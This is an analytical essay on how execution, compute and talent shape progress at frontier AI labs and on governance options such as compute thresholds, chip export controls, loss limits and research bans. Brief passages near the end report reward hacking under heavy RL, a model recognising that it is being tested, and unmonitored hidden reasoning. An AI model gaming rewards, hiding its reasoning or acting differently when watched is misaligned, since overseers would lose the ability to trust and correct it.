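Here E measures execution. A lab whose E is 20 per cent higher than its rival's progresses 20 per cent faster with the same inputs. To keep up, the rival would need about 1.5 times the research compute (1.2^(1/0.45)), which is roughly OpenAI's lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025. Fairly small differences in management could therefore decide the order of the leading labs. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would need an E 2.8 times as high to keep up.

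Nobody has tried this experiment on a frontier lab. Google comes closest, because it reorganised its AI research in 2023 and again in 2026.

### Google before and after the merger

At the end of 2022 Google designed its own AI chips, made huge profits from search and owned two of the world's strongest research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Yet OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, first, using the transformer, which came from Google Brain. Google's management reportedly responded with a "code red" over the threat to search, according to The Next Web.

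In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the two groups into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Pichai said he wanted "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google" (Alba and Love, 2023). Hassabis told staff in a memo that they needed to move faster, improve "collaboration and execution" and simplify their decision-making (Google DeepMind, 2023).

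Epoch AI's capability index compares Google's models with the best rival model at each release:

| Google model | Release | Score | Best rival at the time | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 115 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 117 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127 | GPT-4o | 129 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 145 | o1 | 143 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | GPT-5 Pro | 150 |
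| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |

PaLM 2 came out within a month of the merger, so the old organisation built it. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the middle size of its generation, and Flash models are small and cheap, so those two rows exaggerate Google's lag.

The gap shrank from 11 points to 2 in the first year. This is weak evidence that the merger helped, because other labs caught up with GPT-4 at about the same time. Anthropic caught up in February 2024, and Mistral AI, with far fewer chips, did in July.

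The next 18 months are better evidence. Between May 2024 and November 2025, Google's best score rose by 26 points, while OpenAI's rose by 21. A merger may take time to work, which would explain the delay. According to *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese article on Google's reorganisations, Hassabis said it took a year to 18 months to make DeepMind the "engine room" of the whole company.

Google's compute grew quickly too, but OpenAI's grew slightly faster in 2025, so compute alone does not explain why Google gained on it. Talent might explain it, since in 2024 Google brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and made him a co-leader of Gemini. Google also led only briefly. By the release dates in Epoch AI's index, Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for 16 days and Gemini 3 Pro for 23.

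### Falling behind again

After an update in February 2026, Google released only smaller models until the end of September. Pichai had promised a major release for June, but Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model most people expected, never came out (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). By August, Google had delayed its new flagship by two months because internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding (The Business Times, *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, 2026).

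People close to the company disagreed about the cause. One DeepMind employee told Axios that Google had not prioritized coding agents while it rushed to defend search against ChatGPT. Others blamed low morale, partly over a contract with the American military. Shazeer had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, had joined Anthropic. Google denied that morale was holding back its models and said it was losing AI staff more slowly than a year earlier, according to ifeng's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report.

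Part of the slump was due to timing. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. A lab that starts level with the leader and releases nothing for nine months will fall about 10 points behind, even if its research is going well.

On 5 August Hassabis handed day-to-day control to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became chairman. Google also concentrated its AI leadership in California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had both helped lead Gemini, left to found a startup.

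Two days later SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had almost no chance of retaking the lead. According to *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026), SemiAnalysis blamed the loss of RL researchers and very inefficient allocation of compute. Within eight weeks Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which it said beat GPT-6 Astra on several tests. Some employees reportedly found Argon disappointing, though Google disputed this. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced an even stronger version.

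According to Cailian Press' *谷歌连发“王炸”模型* (2026), Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 by late November and was challenging Anthropic, which still led. SemiAnalysis may turn out to be right that Google will not regain first place, but it dismissed DeepMind too early.

The August reorganisation cannot explain much of this recovery. Google was testing its delayed flagship before the change, and eight weeks is very little time to develop a new one. Kavukcuoglu credited AI systems that help improve their successors. If he is right, Google's recovery came partly from a new way of using compute, which its rivals are also using.

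### Dividing up the compute

Pooling compute was one aim of the 2023 merger. If two groups in a company each have enough compute for one training run, the re-estimated scaling law implies that combining it in a single run would lower the reducible part of the loss by about 12 per cent. A merger can also end duplication. If each group uses 40 per cent of its experimental compute on questions the other is also testing, running those tests once frees a fifth of their combined experimental compute.

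Concentrating work in one team is risky because that team can make a large mistake. If two approaches each have an independent 50 per cent chance of working, a company that tries both has a 75 per cent chance that at least one works.

Products compete with research for chips. Pichai has spent an hour a week deciding which of Google's projects and teams get them. In October 2026 he said that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim, and that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). SemiAnalysis had concluded in August that the cloud business had won out over Gemini in competing for compute. Pichai did not say how much compute research receives, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

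Even a chief executive can change a lab's total compute only slowly. Pichai said Google's supply in 2026 reflected choices he had made in 2024. He also thinks some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient methods, according to 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. That may be true, but a manager who is short of chips has an obvious reason to say so.

### Choosing ideas and keeping runs going

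A lab also has to decide from small experiments which ideas to test in a large one. Suppose it tests 100 ideas, of which 10 would help at full scale, and its small tests pass 80 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The lab would then scale up 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones, so fewer than a third would work. If stricter tests passed the same 8 good ideas but only 5 per cent of the bad ones, nearly two-thirds would work.

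Designing such tests takes talent, but getting every team to use them, including teams with powerful leaders, depends on how the lab is run. Microsoft AI used shared tests at several model sizes when it trained MAI-Thinking-1, whereas Meta's research groups reportedly argued over Behemoth's direction without anyone settling the dispute.

Large runs also break down often. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. The run stopped 466 times, 419 of them unplanned, or nearly eight unplanned stops a day. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of the unplanned stops. A single faulty chip can stop the whole run because the chips depend on each other's results at every step.

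Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, so each stop took up less than 17 minutes on average. Software handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

The problem gets worse as the number of chips grows. With 100,000 chips and the same failure rate per chip, the run would stop about every 27 minutes. If each stop lost 17 minutes, only about 40 per cent of the time would go to training. A lab that cut the loss to 3 minutes would raise this to about 90 per cent and get more than twice as much training from the same chips.

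Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data can be worth even more. But choosing it well depends on cooperation between the semi-isolated teams Raffel described.

### What went wrong with OpenAI's pretraining?

After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining and that Gemini 3 was so good because Google had improved its own pretraining. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his researchers to expect "rough vibes."

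OpenAI's staff have confirmed part of this. In April 2025, members of the team that trained GPT-4.5 said on the company's podcast that they had begun the run with unsolved problems. They traced several faults that had looked unrelated to one rare bug in a standard function for adding up numbers. In December, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told an interviewer that the company had put so much into reasoning models that it had lost some of its strength in pretraining. He said he had spent about six months helping to rebuild it.

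Chen's account suggests that OpenAI's priorities caused the trouble. A shortage of chips is an unlikely cause, since OpenAI's supply was growing very fast. The account does not establish how many large runs failed, or that the trouble lasted the full two years that gw suspects. By August 2026 SemiAnalysis believed that OpenAI had solved the problem, which fits the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that year.

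It is harder to say whether OpenAI was badly run. Between September 2024 and June 2026, an OpenAI model held first place on Epoch AI's index for all but 39 days. Neglecting pretraining may have been a reasonable tradeoff for getting ahead in reasoning.

### Is execution only a name for what is left over?

Economists attribute any growth in output that labour and capital can't explain to productivity, and in 1956 Moses Abramovitz called this remainder a "measure of our ignorance." E has the same weakness if one calculates it by dividing a lab's progress by what its compute and staff predict, because every error in those figures ends up in E.

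The errors are large. The top of Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's compute at the end of 2024 is more than three times the bottom. Using one end instead of the other changes the calculated E by a factor of 1.8, far more than the 20 per cent difference that could decide the order of the leaders. The quality of a lab's staff is even harder to measure. A firm's general management also cannot explain the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same firm.

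People also tend to judge a lab's management by its latest model. After Gemini 3 succeeded, Hassabis credited speed, focus and a lack of infighting. Half a year later, 肖 blamed Google's delays on conflicts between DeepMind and the rest of the company, although the organisation had hardly changed.

Execution would be a better explanation if people measured it before they knew the results. Labs already record how much chip time they lose to faults, how much of their chips' capacity they use and how much compute goes to projects they later abandon. If these figures predicted which lab would improve fastest, after allowing for compute and staff, execution would be more than a label for whatever those two inputs leave unexplained. xAI's reported utilisation of 11 per cent is a rare example of a measure of execution that does not depend on how good the model turned out to be.

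An experiment would be more convincing. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants and reported in 2013 that it raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year. A lab changing how it allocates compute could start with randomly chosen teams, keeping their staff and budgets the same. By the formula above, a 17 per cent gain would be equivalent to having about 1.4 times the research compute, though a frontier lab may have less room for improvement than a textile plant.

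## What follows for governance if compute is what limits progress?

Governments can do little about how well a lab is run, but they can track how many chips it has. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data or methods. Frontier training takes thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. A government can stop someone from getting a chip, but it can't take back a method that people have already copied. Officials can measure chips by their number and speed. Finally, chip production depends on a few companies: Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones.

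A government can therefore find out who is able to train a large model, steer chips towards some users and cut off those who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power. Detection is also imprecise in practice. When Cottier and Bye estimated the compute at Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images, the top of their range was nearly four times the bottom.

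Controlling chips is useful only to the extent that compute limits what developers can do. A tenfold shortage of compute seems very hard to overcome, but a 1.5-fold shortage does not. Chip policy is therefore likely to be better at keeping a developer well behind than at deciding which of the leaders comes first.

### Thresholds on training compute

Several laws require extra oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or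 its number of users.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and RL. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. 机器之心 reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have included some models whose ability comes from someone else's large training run.

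Estimates for some well-known models show where these thresholds fall:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | Unknown | No |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 7 × 10^24 before RL | Not before RL | Unlikely |
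| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

Anthropic may still fall under California's law because of its largest models. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5. But the law requires a report at release only for models above the threshold, so a smaller Claude model could advance the frontier without one. The EU's compute count may also be higher than Anthropic's, because the AI Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic data.

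### How efficiency erodes a threshold

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. The threshold was about five times the compute probably used to train GPT-4, so it was meant for the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A fixed threshold catches less as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take

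C / g^t

after t years. With sixfold growth, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need

10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

in two years. At 40 per cent of their top speed, nearly 8,000 H100s could do today's run in a year. Two years later, about 220 would be enough. With threefold growth the figure would be about 880, still small enough to be hard to find from outside.

A compute threshold will stay effective for longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that new methods help small training runs less than large ones. The delay before a dangerous capability becomes cheap is also useful, because the largest developers usually reach it first and others can use the time to prepare.

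Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the previous year's Falcon with 180 billion, though by the usual rule of thumb it took about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker also noted that distillation, or letting a model work longer on each answer, can improve it while adding little to its training compute. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

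In 2024 this was mainly a problem of small models catching up with older large ones. By late 2026 it affected the best models as well. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心. A tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year, or about two years at threefold a year, so lawmakers would soon have to lower the threshold again. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would still fall below the new threshold.

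Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat them as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, not as an exact measure of danger. A developer can estimate the compute for a run before starting it, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. That is a good reason to have a threshold, but a filter that misses many of the best models needs a backup. The EU's backup is the Commission's power to designate models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them.

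### Chip export controls

Export controls restrict the hardware, so they limit everything a developer does with compute and not only its largest run. The American controls on AI chips began in October 2022. At first they covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, which is why Nvidia made the H800 with slower links for China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now judges chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

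TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, far above the main US export-control limit of 4,800. Because the rule depends on a number, chip designers know exactly what they have to change, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but very fast memory.

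The US government has since changed its export policy more than once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce these rules. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. According to text in the Federal Register, a seller could ship no more than half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as to customers in the United States, and the buyer had to prevent prohibited users from gaining remote access.

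Chinese companies could also rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The bureau had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more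 than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and counts linked data centres together. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Exports to qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt. The rule formally removes most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights, so the remaining controls apply mainly to hardware.

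In H100s, the remote-access limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A cluster of that size could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four months, but would need about ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Tencent has agreed to use 15,000 B200s in Japan, which is more than forty times the limit. The rule should therefore make the largest rentals much harder, if the government can find out who the customers are.

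A Chinese lab could perhaps still rent just under 760 H100s from each of several unlinked data centres. It couldn't easily combine them for one large run, but it could use them for separate experiments. The limit will also become less effective over time, as a training threshold does. By the end of 2028, with sixfold efficiency growth, 760 H100s will be able to match today's 10^26 FLOP run in about three and a half months.

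If the United States halved the compute available to Chinese developers, the simple formula for the lag between the two countries implies that China would fall roughly another three months behind, assuming both countries keep using the same methods. Barnett argues in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival states, because those states probably already have enough chips for the necessary experiments. If so, the controls mostly limit how far Chinese labs can scale up a good idea and how many customers they can serve.

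### Could governments limit research compute instead?

A cap of 10^26 FLOP on each training run would hardly restrict a lab like Anthropic, whose final runs use only a small part of its compute, but a cap on its total research compute could restrict it a great deal.

Barnett considers two kinds of cap on compute. One gives each developer a budget of operations, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, which could reset after an audit. Chips that count their own operations could help enforce this budget. The other limits the hardware a developer may own or use, for example to five H100s. A registry of chips, with a way to verify their location, could help enforce this limit.

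About half of the innovations in his catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, so he concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He suggests combining caps with legal restrictions.

A cap could have a larger effect than that count implies, both because it might block the innovations that help most at large scale and because the catalogue leaves out reinforcement learning. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is close to 1, a cap on research compute would slow a lab but not stop it.

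### Should developers agree on a limit for pretraining loss?

In late 2026 the leading labs began discussing slowing down together, which they call pacing the frontier. They are mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human oversight.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects new transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, the recent rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months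 after that.

Loss has an important advantage over training compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. A lab that halves the compute it needs can train a better model without crossing a compute threshold, but the improvement still lowers the loss. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute for this reason. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins.

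Comparing labs by loss per token is difficult, however, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25 per cent, for a loss of −ln 0.25, or 1.39. Another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. The word is just as likely, but the loss per token is only 0.69. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily create a shared dataset for testing all labs.

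Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

He also argues, in 机器之心's account, that labs could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, they could change how they adjust the learning rate near the end of training, or add another training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this wouldn't hurt the lab if the model performed just as well after RL. To look worse on an index of finished models' capabilities, a lab would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results.

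Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining could push labs towards much heavier RL on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in how one rewards the model can teach it to chase high scores in harmful ways. When Anthropic compared four models that went through the same later training, scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

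Better pretraining also carries a risk, because it can let models do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts this risk but expects better pretrained models to make better monitors. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs and examine unreleased models.

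Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit despite its faults. They worry that RL alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect labs to keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stops them from using. Capabilities could jump if someone later lifted or broke the limit, and anyone who stole the methods could use them sooner.

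### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit what goes into AI research instead of what comes out. Each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. At first the figures could go into the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. The company would then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. An invented example shows the shares before and after:

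| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company could keep its chips and earn more from customers, which makes the plan easier to accept than a ban on buying hardware. They roughly estimate in their post announcing it that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put something more durable in place.

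How much the cap would slow research depends on how far researchers can make up for compute. Including customer data that the lab trains on, the example company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities, so a 15 per cent cap means a 4.4-fold cut. By the formula Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt, progress would continue at

(1 / 4.4)^0.45 ≈ 51 per cent

of its previous rate. With equal weights, it would be 56 per cent if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58 and 37 per cent if it is 0.5. The slowdown would be larger if AI agents do much of the research, because the cap also covers the compute they run on.

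A cap that limits capabilities compute to a percentage of a company's total allows more of it as the company buys more chips. If total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a 15 per cent cap will allow as much capabilities compute after about 15 months as the company uses now. A lasting slowdown would need a falling percentage or a limit on the absolute amount.

Companies would also have reasons to cheat. They could run experiments on computers outside the audit or mislabel capabilities research. Much safety research improves capabilities too, and Dean and Larsen count work that does both as capabilities research. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to evade it.

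A cap that cut every participating lab's research compute by the same percentage would not change how those labs rank by compute, but labs outside the agreement could catch up. If the American leaders progressed at half speed and Chinese labs kept their previous pace, a seven-month lag would close in about 14 months. Catching up would probably take longer, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

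## What follows for governance if researchers are what limits progress?

Chip controls limit what a lab can do with its researchers' ideas, but they don't restrict the researchers or the ideas themselves. A government that thinks talent is what limits progress can try to attract researchers, stop them from leaving, control what they share or forbid some of their work. Because they are scarce, researchers can also pressure the labs that employ them.

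### Letting researchers in

Immigration is the quickest way for a country to gain trained researchers, and the United States depends on it heavily. In the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample of conference authors, 2,145 more people worked in the United States than had earned their first degree there, while 1,729 fewer worked in China than had earned their first degree there.

American companies mostly use the H-1B visa for skilled workers, which has an annual cap, and the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has none. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country, at first for 12 months. Frontier labs pay their researchers extremely well, so they hardly fit the argument of the fee's supporters that employers use the visa to replace Americans with cheaper workers. The labs can easily pay the fee,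 but many of the universities and young startups that train their future hires can't. China, by contrast, made entry easier in October 2025 with its K visa, which lets young scientists and engineers come without an invitation from an employer.

American policy towards Chinese students has been stricter and less steady. Since June 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they have ties to organisations that support China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Three months later Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

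Limits on Chinese students are meant to keep sensitive knowledge from reaching the Chinese military. The main objection is that they may strengthen China's labs. An American lab can use a chip that the United States refuses to sell to China, but a Chinese student who is turned away will probably work in China or a third country.

Carnegie's sample includes about 5,700 authors with a first degree from China. The share of them working in China rose by 12 percentage points in three years, which amounts to roughly 700 more people than at the 2022 rate. Visa limits explain only part of the change, since China's AI industry also offers more jobs than it used to. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of researchers are also moving back from abroad.

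The effect may be larger for people who are not yet well known. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst based in Singapore, expects elite researchers to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers move less. Li thinks the main loss will be tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together.

### Stopping researchers from leaving

China has begun to restrict travel by its AI researchers. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. In September it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news report *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). Bloomberg's sources did not describe a complete ban, and it is unclear whether all the families face the same limits.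 China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, managers of state companies and important university researchers, according to another Taiwanese report, *愈管愈寬！* (吳, 2026).

A published regulation that took effect on 15 September is narrower. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that these bans have no fixed time limit. Officials must give written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

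Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials are not allowed to stop someone from leaving solely because of that person's job or employer. Yet the approvals that Bloomberg describes seem to depend on a person's job or employer, so officials may be relying on other powers or on informal pressure. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders will learn how broadly China applies the regulation only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

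Officials became more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced it to undo. But travel limits could make the problem worse. The Ukrainian site InternetUA cites Bloomberg as suggesting that ambitious researchers may leave early in their careers. The limits also restrict the right to leave one's own country, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognizes. And they do little to keep knowledge at home while labs such as DeepSeek publish their methods.

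### Controlling what researchers share

Under the US "deemed export" rule, a company or university needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even in a conversation inside the country. The rule covers only technologies on a control list, and it exempts published information and most university research meant for publication. The list includes a good deal of chipmaking technology, but a researcher generally does not need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a better way to train a language model.

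Extending the rule to training methods would hamper labs in the United States, because so many of their researchers come from abroad. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover, but labs would still need licences for a lot of their staff or would have to keep them off important projects. These restrictions would make researchers less productive in a country that is trying to stay ahead in talent.

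China is considering wider controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies could still offer their models abroad through apps and websites. The proposal also exempts technology made public in papers or open-source releases, so it would mainly affect methods that labs have kept secret. Officials had earlier talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

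Labs can also protect their secrets themselves, but training methods are harder to guard than model weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a lab can watch for a transfer of that size out of its network. This kind of monitoring is less useful for a training method, because its main idea may fit on one page or in someone's memory.

The law can punish people who copy files, but it is much harder to stop them from using what they remember. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. But California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Britain sometimes does, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had made some staff in Britain wait up to a year, on full pay, before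 joining a rival.

Contracts that make departing researchers wait a year before joining a rival can matter a great deal, since a lab whose methods are a year old needs several times the leader's compute to keep up. But these contracts restrict workers' freedom, and a lab that tells each team only what it needs to know will find it harder to combine their work.

### Restricting the research itself

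The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to ban some AI research. Its staff argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and inspect all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

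Scher and colleagues do not think these limits would work for long by themselves. Under optimistic assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, governments have to cut the permitted cluster size just as fast to get the same protection. After t years the limit would be

16 / 3^t H100s

This falls below one chip in about two and a half years, or in about a year and a half if efficiency improves sixfold a year. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, since by one estimate the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

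The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training across scattered computers. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

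Restrictions on research would be difficult to enforce. Many past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable." Governments would have a better chance of finding the larger experiments that show whether an idea works at scale. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, from code reviews to sting operations, and thinks the law would also deter people directly. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative.

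Even that might leave a problem. If research labour fell to a tenth and compute stayed the same, the formula Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt implies that progress would continue at

0.1^0.55 ≈ 28 per cent

of its earlier rate. Starting from threefold yearly gains, the limit on cluster size would then take about nine years to fall below one chip. If labour fell to 1 per cent, it would take more than thirty. The formula describes legal labs, and scattered lawbreakers with few chips would probably make slower progress. On these assumptions, an imperfect ban could still buy a lot of time.

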